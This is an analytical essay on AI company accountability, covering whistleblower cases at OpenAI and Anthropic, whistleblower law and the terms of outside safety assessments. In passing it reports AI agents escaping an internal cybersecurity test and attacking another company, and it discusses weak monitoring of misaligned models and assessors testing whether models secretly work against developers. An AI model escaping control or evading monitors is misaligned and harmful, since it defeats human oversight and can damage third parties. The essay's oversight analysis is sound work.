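Outsiders rarely hear about concerns that a company has dealt with internally. They mostly know about cases where internal channels failed, which makes those channels look worse than they are.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI until April 2024, says he got into trouble for giving some directors a memo in which he argued that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. OpenAI gave him a formal warning and later dismissed him for an alleged leak. The company has said that his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi recounts that Aschenbrenner had also refused to sign the employees' letter of November 2023 demanding that the board resign, but cautions that this is only Aschenbrenner's side of the story.

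Frontier AI companies pay their employees partly in stock, and employees who lose their jobs also lose any stock that has not yet vested. At a private company, managers may control who can sell shares and when. At a listed company such as Anthropic, an employee's public warning could lower the value of their own shares and their colleagues' shares.

Immigration status adds to the pressure. A foreign researcher on an H-1B visa, the usual US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Employees also have reason to protect their reputations, because there are few frontier AI companies, and many of the outside safety groups that might hire a whistleblower depend on those companies for access.

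Confidentiality agreements cover almost everything an AI researcher does. Federal trade-secrets law lets employees disclose secrets in confidence to a lawyer or an official to report suspected lawbreaking. It doesn't protect employees who go to a journalist or whose concern is about conduct that is legal.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

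Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that April, refused to sign the agreement and said so publicly. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. On 17 May, the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreement's terms in Vox.

Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the clause should not have been in its documents. "I did not know this was happening and I should have," he added. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and he took responsibility for the delay.

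On 22 May Vox reported on the documents, including papers that Altman had signed in April 2023 for the company through which employees held their equity. These papers gave OpenAI several ways to cancel that equity or stop former employees from selling it. Other executives had signed exit letters that spelled out the threat to employees' equity. When one departing employee asked for more time to decide, OpenAI replied that refusing to sign could affect their equity.

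Altman's signature made his denial much less convincing, and outsiders learned of it only from the leaked papers. It does not prove that he knew about the clauses, since chief executives sign long documents drafted by lawyers and he may not have read them. But even if he was telling the truth, his company had been pressing people into silence for at least a year without his finding out. Anyone who took the lack of complaints from former employees as a good sign was therefore mistaken.

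On 23 May, six days after the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them. Sayidali and colleagues point out that Kokotajlo had little legal protection and that OpenAI backed down because of the press coverage.

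Whistleblower Network News reported that anonymous OpenAI employees had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and that senators had asked about agreements that might stop staff from reporting risks to regulators. A letter published by Senator Schatz's office noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers and asked whether OpenAI did so itself. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote to Altman about the "discrepancy" between his public comments and reports of OpenAI's actions.

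Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged this in July 2024 and admitted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention the clause. He said Anthropic had started removing the clauses in June and would not enforce them against anyone with a safety concern. Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic threatened vested equity, so its version was much milder than OpenAI's. But it began changing its agreements only after OpenAI was criticized.

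### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six of the thirteen withheld their names. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", as The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* quotes. The letter, which VentureBeat reprinted, asked each company to accept four principles:

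- It would not forbid or punish criticism about risks, for example by withholding vested equity.
- It would give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- It would let employees discuss risks in public, provided they protected trade secrets.
- It would not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

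The last principle is the most demanding for a company because an employee can misjudge a risk, or publish something that helps a thief or a rival, and the company cannot undo the damage. But without some protection for employees who go public as a last resort, a company could ignore every internal report.

OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). This was a weak answer, because the signatories had complained that they had nobody to talk to except the companies themselves. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories called the company reckless but offered few details. Confidentiality agreements explain part of that, but readers still had little to check.

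OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy, the Raising Concerns Policy, in October 2024. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was still the only one of seven companies to have published such a policy in full. An outsider should ask the other six for theirs. The text of a policy shows who receives reports, whether contractors and former staff can use the channel, and whether employees may go to a regulator without telling the company first. To learn whether managers follow the policy, an outsider would also need to know how many reports came in, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who made them still work there.

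### Whom the law protects

SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A recruiter or product designer who learned the same facts would not be covered. A covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company who has authority over them or can investigate the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

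The company may not punish an employee for making such a report or make employees sign anything that prevents it. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform officers and directors of reports every quarter. SB 53 does not protect an employee who goes to the press.

The European Union protects more people. Under a 2019 directive, employers may not retaliate against workers, contractors, job applicants or former staff who report breaches of certain EU laws. The directive also protects people who go to the press if official channels fail to act or the danger is imminent. From 2 August 2026, the protection is due to cover reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act, and the EU's AI Office has had an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. But the directive covers only breaches of law, and it would probably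 do little for a researcher in San Francisco whose American employer dismissed them for reporting to EU authorities.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for employees of AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Both proposals would protect people who report concerns inside or outside the company, and would stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. Neither had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August, but outsiders can check whether the final defence act includes the amendment.

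### Dangerous but legal

Most US whistleblower laws protect people who report that an employer has broken a rule, but many of the worst risks from frontier AI involve no violation. Grassley's bill would protect anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not it is illegal. Federal employees have worked under the same standard for decades, which may reassure any companies that fear many mistaken reports exposing their secrets. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required those employees to wait for a catastrophe before reporting. Among the states, they single out New York for protecting more than reports of legal violations.

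SB 53 covers dangers that break no law only if they are catastrophic risks, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Suppose an OpenAI employee had told California's attorney general in June 2026 that the agents in the cybersecurity test were likely to escape and break into another company. The agents later did that, but no deaths or injuries have come to light and the damage was probably far below $1 billion. To be sure of protection, the employee would have needed reasonable cause to fear something much worse than what happened.

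The employee could instead report a breach of SB 53 itself, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. That may not have helped either, because OpenAI's framework for regulators mostly leaves out models used only inside the company, and the agents escaped from an internal test. When a company promises less in its framework for regulators, its employees have fewer breaches they can safely report.

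### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at Anthropic for four months, wrote on X that people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had quit to raise the alarm and given up his equity. He also accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead without acting responsibly (BNN Bloomberg, *‘AI could kill all humans’*, 2026).

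Several people who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon under their own names. Evan Hubinger wrote that he was "correct" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers thought human extinction was possible within the next few years.

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action. The reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff and included Republicans such as Senator Ted Cruz, who said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks. Others proposed a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems, a ban on superintelligence and a special committee. But a senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility.

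A week later, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), but senators said none of the bills was moving (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). By 29 September, the Senate's bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Coxon's post had drawn three weeks of attention but had not led to a law. Four days after the post, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, but he might have done so anyway.

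Coxon's two claims need to be judged separately as evidence about Anthropic's leaders. He was well placed to know what his colleagues believed, and two of them confirmed it, so outsiders can be confident that some of the company's researchers consider extinction a real possibility. That did not expose a gap between what Anthropic said in public and in private, because its leaders had been giving similar warnings. His accusation of irresponsibility would matter more, but the colleagues' quoted statements are about the danger and don't clearly endorse the accusation. Coxon had also spent only four months at the company, so he might have known little about how its leaders made decisions.

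Hubinger and Marks also showed that Anthropic's staff could say alarming things in public. But this was an easy test of the company's tolerance, because they agreed with much of what their chief executive had said. An employee who accused the company of breaking a particular promise would be a better test of that tolerance.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt'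 firing of safety team members*).

The three dismissed employees published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups on 8 October. They denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to a news site, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They urged OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and to honour its promise to admit outside auditors. They feared that the company would use their dismissals to justify restricting METR's work, and wrote that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past".

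Each of the three researchers gave a different account of why OpenAI had dismissed them. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety before its near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on ways to keep models monitorable, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from anything he shared, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

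OpenAI replied the next day that it had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," it said in the statement quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It praised the three researchers' work and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not say publicly what they were.

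According to reports later that month, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs. All three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met, so the company had a reason unrelated to safety research to be stricter about secrets.

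Outsiders can't tell who is right. A leaker would use disappearing messages, but many people in the industry use them for privacy, and they also destroy evidence that could clear an innocent person. OpenAI may have legal reasons for giving no details about former staff, but without them nobody can test its account. Both accounts could be partly true, since the researchers may have broken a rule that the company would have overlooked in someone less troublesome. To find out, an investigator would have to compare their treatment with that of other employees who broke the same rule.

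Even if the three dismissed employees' account is true, SB 53 would probably not have helped them, because it does not protect disclosures to outside researchers such as METR or Greenblatt. The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. The Democrats also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information.

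A similar dispute had arisen in January, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed the release of an erotic version of ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". A company with thousands of employees will sometimes dismiss a safety researcher for ordinary reasons, and journalists are much more likely to report that than the dismissal of a salesperson. Several such cases in one year are a reason to look harder at OpenAI, but they don't establish that it retaliates.

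Whatever the reason for the October dismissals, they can deter other employees, who now know that contact with outside safety groups may put their jobs at risk. OpenAI has not told the public exactly what the three did wrong. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This slightly overstates their control, because Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI did. But when an incident has no outside victim to report it, the public may depend entirely on the company and its staff to disclose it.

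### How much weight to give an employee's account

A report is worth more if the speaker saw or heard the events directly. In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, said he had resigned because he "lost faith" that the company would make responsible decisions about AGI. He also said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models. The first statement is mainly his opinion of the company's leaders, while the second describes something he was in a position to know and that an investigator with access to the security records could check.

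Documents are better evidence than an employee's account because they don't depend on anyone's memory or mood. The exit papers damaged OpenAI more than anything Kokotajlo could have said about them. An employee who can't release a document can still give its date, author and recipients, so that a journalist or court knows what to ask for. If the company responds to a precise allegation with a general statement about its values, it has not rebutted the allegation.

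An outsider should also ask what the speaker stood to lose or gain. Kokotajlo risked a large sum of money to keep his freedom to speak, which is strong evidence that he meant what he said, though a sincere person can still be wrong. Some former employees also have something to gain, such as an audience or a job at a rival. Current employees who praise their leaders usually own stock and want to be promoted, so they risk nothing by praising them.

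Agreement between witnesses is stronger evidence when they reached their views independently. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed support one another's accounts, but they wrote their letter together and share an interest in clearing their names. The OpenAI employees who demanded Altman's return in 2023 also signed a joint letter, so their number is weaker evidence than it seems. The reports about OpenAI's promise of computing power were more convincing because Leike's public complaint matched what Fortune's sources said.

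Silence from employees is hard to interpret because its weight as evidence depends on how likely they would be to speak out about a problem. In an invented example, an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is hiding a serious problem, and that 20 employees would know about it. If each has a 2% chance of speaking out, all 20 will stay quiet about 67% of the time (0.98^20). Assuming nobody speaks out when there is no problem, silence should lower the outsider's estimate only from 50% to 40%. If safer conditions raised each employee's chance of speaking out to 20%, all 20 would stay quiet about 1% of the time, and silence should lower the estimate to about 1%.

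The calculation assumes that the employees decide independently, but they face the same contracts and see the same dismissals, so they are likely to stay quiet together. This makes their silence even weaker evidence. A lack of alarming research from a company is also weak evidence. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people at OpenAI who tried to publish work on the risks of AGI met a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish.

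Saunders resigned in February 2024 without giving a reason, and when someone asked him for one, he said "no comment". He told the Senate why he had resigned seven months later.

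## Admitting outside assessors to the company

Saunders had left OpenAI by the time he testified, so he could describe what he remembered but could not go back and check it. An outside assessor is an independent organisation that uses non-public information to examine a company's models, safeguards or claims. It can ask for the records and publish its findings while the issue is still unresolved, and its staff don't depend on the managers they question for promotion. But the company usually decides whether to admit assessors, what to show them and what they must keep confidential.

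Assessors are best at finding out whether a company's safety claims are accurate. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR had read the private version, which was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly have passed two already. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement wasn't false, but it sounded more certain than Anthropic was, and only someone with both versions could see that.

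An assessor can also find out whether a company followed its own rules by comparing them with logs, dates and approvals. Incident records, messages and interviews could show whether bad news reached the people who needed it. At OpenAI, for example, an assessor could find out who saw the advice of 27 June that stopping the cybersecurity test "was not required", and whether anyone told Kolter's committee. That would reveal more about OpenAI's leaders than any test of a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and norms as on the model, and that tests shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident.

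Assessors can't determine what leaders will do under future pressure. Minutes might be good evidence that executives accepted an expensive delay last spring, but assessors couldn't tell from them how the same people would behave if the next delay threatened the company's survival.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue that publishing more documents isn't enough, because many important details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. They propose giving auditors deep, secure access to non-public information, so that auditors can verify a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would examine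 the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions.

Some of the proposal's 48 authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do such assessments and would benefit from more of them. That is a reason to look closely at the details, though experience of assessing companies probably made the proposal better.

Its central idea is a scale of AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell a reader how much confidence an audit can support.

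| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
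| AAL-3 | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions | The full range of systems, procedures and risks, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to detect a company that is trying to mislead the auditor | That no deception large enough to matter has taken place | Not yet feasible |

Higher levels of audit should come with more access. This can include the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

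AAL-4 matters most for judging leaders' intentions because it is the only level on the scale that can rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level, and today's assessors are much better able to catch carelessness and exaggeration than deliberate concealment.

Brundage and colleagues also want every conclusion to be listed with the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A company that changed its monitoring a week after an audit could no longer cite the result.

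The proposed rules on independence cover money, careers and control over the work. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when moving between industry and audit jobs. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures and could widen their enquiries if they found something unexpected. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report even if the public got a redacted one.

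### When the client pays and chooses

Outside assessment of AI companies resembles financial auditing in many ways. A company listed in the United States must have an independent firm audit its accounts, and it can't edit the auditor's opinion. If it replaces the auditor, it has to tell investors about recent disagreements between them. Frontier AI companies have mostly had no such duties and have negotiated their own terms with each assessor, though Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

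Financial auditing also shows what can go wrong. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted what else auditors could sell to their clients, made independent directors responsible for hiring them, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect their work. Companies still pay their own auditors, even after those reforms. Brundage and colleagues want a similar oversight body for AI, an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation.

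Safety evidence is often ambiguous, and even an honest auditor who hopes to be invited back may settle doubtful points in the client's favour. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

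A company's choice of assessor can distort the result even if every assessor is honest. In a hypothetical case, a company has a serious problem, and each of three assessors has an independent 20% chance of missing it. If the company must publish the first assessor's report, it has a 20% chance of a clean result. If it can hire all three confidentially and publish only the most favorable report, the chance rises to 49% (1 − 0.8³).

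Some AI assessors have dealt with the payment problem by refusing money. METR took none from Anthropic for its recent work there. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offered compensation to all its assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. But a company can also influence assessors through access. An organisation that studies frontier models needs access to them, and a company that dislikes one report can invite someone else next time. The Gujarat experiment stopped factories from choosing their auditors as well as from paying them, whereas AI companies can still choose assessors that refuse money.

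Friendships matter too. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, because METR would have to withdraw if it followed accountants' rules on conflicts of interest, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke. Since Gyges wrote this in mid-September 2026, METR has published two reviews critical of Anthropic. They count against the idea that METR is too close to the company to criticise it, but Gyges's point about authority still stands.

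### METR on Anthropic's claim of low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the danger from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. The company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also disclosed that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons had a gap that no one noticed for eleven months.

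On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses the rating. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". An assessor in that position can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence but has to take most of the evidence on trust.

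Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. This reassurance may not last, since Anthropic is working to make its models more capable. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

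The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have withheld them for security, since details of failed monitoring could help someone evade it. But the redactions still made the company look safer. Even a careful reader of the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much, and readers learned this only because an outsider had seen the full text.

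METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed verdict in the spring on Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR accepted the claim but found the evidence for it inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. In both cases, a headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been accurate but would have left out most of what METR found.

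Anthropic planned to change its public report after that review. METR published its original review alongside an updated one and recommended that people read the original. It had also reviewed two versions of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage (METR 2026). Keeping the original review public is a good habit, because the criticism can otherwise look mistaken once the company corrects its report.

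METR had much better access in its next project at Anthropic. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, which gives some support to Gyges' complaint about staffing. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same tools and systems as its own risk team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reported these terms in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

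This access let METR learn more, but it could publish less of what it learned. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is plausible because the assessment was about how Anthropic does research so quickly. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had been made, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Because outsiders can't see the redacted evidence, they have to trust METR's account of it instead of Anthropic's.

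Other companies have admitted METR too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases marked in the report. xAI did not take part.

### External review under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a full external review of a Risk Report only if two conditions hold. The report must cover a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version must omit so much that a reasonable safety researcher could not judge whether the conclusions were right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the second condition holds, but the first depends on the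 company's own finding.

The trust can also ask for a review at any time, which is useful for trustees who are not experts in AI safety. But the policy allows that review to be private, in which case it does little for the public.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the trust has to approve them. They must know how safety tests can mislead, and must not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers, and everyone above them in their organisation, may not be related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone at the company. These rules cover the relationships Gyges mentions but not ordinary friendship or a shared office. An organisation could also depend on such companies for most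 of its work and still qualify, because it would not depend on them "entirely".

Reviewers see almost everything, because Anthropic can withhold material from them only where the law forbids sharing it or where sharing it would endanger Anthropic's legal right to treat it as confidential. Anthropic can redact the public version for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, or for other reasons it hasn't listed. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and the reviewers comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified and whether they hid anything relevant to a disagreement. Apart from confidential information, reviewers can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

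METR's October review would not have met these rules, because Anthropic had the right to redact or veto it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed only minor points after hearing the company's comments. METR had accepted the redaction and veto terms before Anthropic announced its new arrangements for evaluators, and it expected different terms in future.

The external review also comes late, when the models may already be in use. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report before it goes to the board and the trust. The external reviewers get it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report, and may later require this. For now, a critical review can embarrass the company without stopping a release.

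The first real test of these rules may be Anthropic's next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027. Anthropic told securities regulators in November that it had met the threshold for automated research. If the report covers a model that Anthropic says crosses that threshold, and the report is as heavily redacted as METR's November findings, a full review should be compulsory. Outsiders can check whether that review appears, and whether Anthropic avoids it by saying that no model covered by the report has crossed the threshold.

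In the policy, Anthropic also promises that a third party will review about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. The review could catch a missed deadline or a missing approval, but it would not cover whether the company's decisions were good.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors, term by term

In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, after Amodei made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table relies on the assessors' announcements and on OpenAI's descriptions, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

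| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then probably its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
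| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

In September, OpenAI published the four areas and seven principles it wanted assessors to work to (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The resulting projects are about models, tests and monitors. None of the published scopes covers whether warnings reach executives or how the company decides to release a model, so the assessors may learn much more about OpenAI's technology than about its leaders. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

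Apollo's staff can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. They must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

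Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information (the agreement calls this attestation) or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects the company from gossip and honest mistakes. But a company would be least willing to confirm claims like an employee's report that an executive ignored a warning, and Apollo may find no other evidence of it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Korbak, Wang and Balesni pointed out in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, one of them a founding member of Apollo, so employees may also be wary of talking at all.

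*Dispute resolution.* According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, a disagreement about access or redactions goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also take it directly to the committee if necessary. The committee will also get the complete, unredacted findings. This may be the most valuable term in the agreement, because until now the committee has depended heavily on what managers chose to pass on.

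OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable for people entering a company with valuable secrets, but they also let OpenAI keep out an investigator it finds inconvenient. At Anthropic, the trust must approve the choice of reviewers for a full external review, whereas Transluce's terms mention no comparable outside approval.

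Goodfire looks the least independent of the four. Mowshowitz thinks its project resembles contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should treat it more as technical help than as a check on the company.

*Publication rights.* OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo and Transluce can both explain how redactions affected their work. OpenAI's principles give the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Transluce controls the text of its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public won't see those results, although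 the committee will. This is a serious gap because OpenAI's worst known incident happened during an internal test.

The terms are nevertheless much better than they were. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI released in November 2025, assessors needed the company's written approval before publishing, and even the terms of the agreement were confidential. A reader of a favourable report might therefore have been unable to find out that OpenAI had approved it.

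OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised, though. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and Mowshowitz says the same of the programme as a whole. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a separate agreement with the White House and did not mention Altman's pledge. A commitment record should list the September promise as partly kept. Mowshowitz still welcomes the programme, which is voluntary and uses credible assessors.

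### What the companies can withdraw

OpenAI can end most of this access by not renewing it. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's lasts four months. Transluce and OpenAI intend to broaden the access in early 2027, but they haven't finalised the details. OpenAI could also renew the agreements on worse terms, or give the next places to friendlier organisations.

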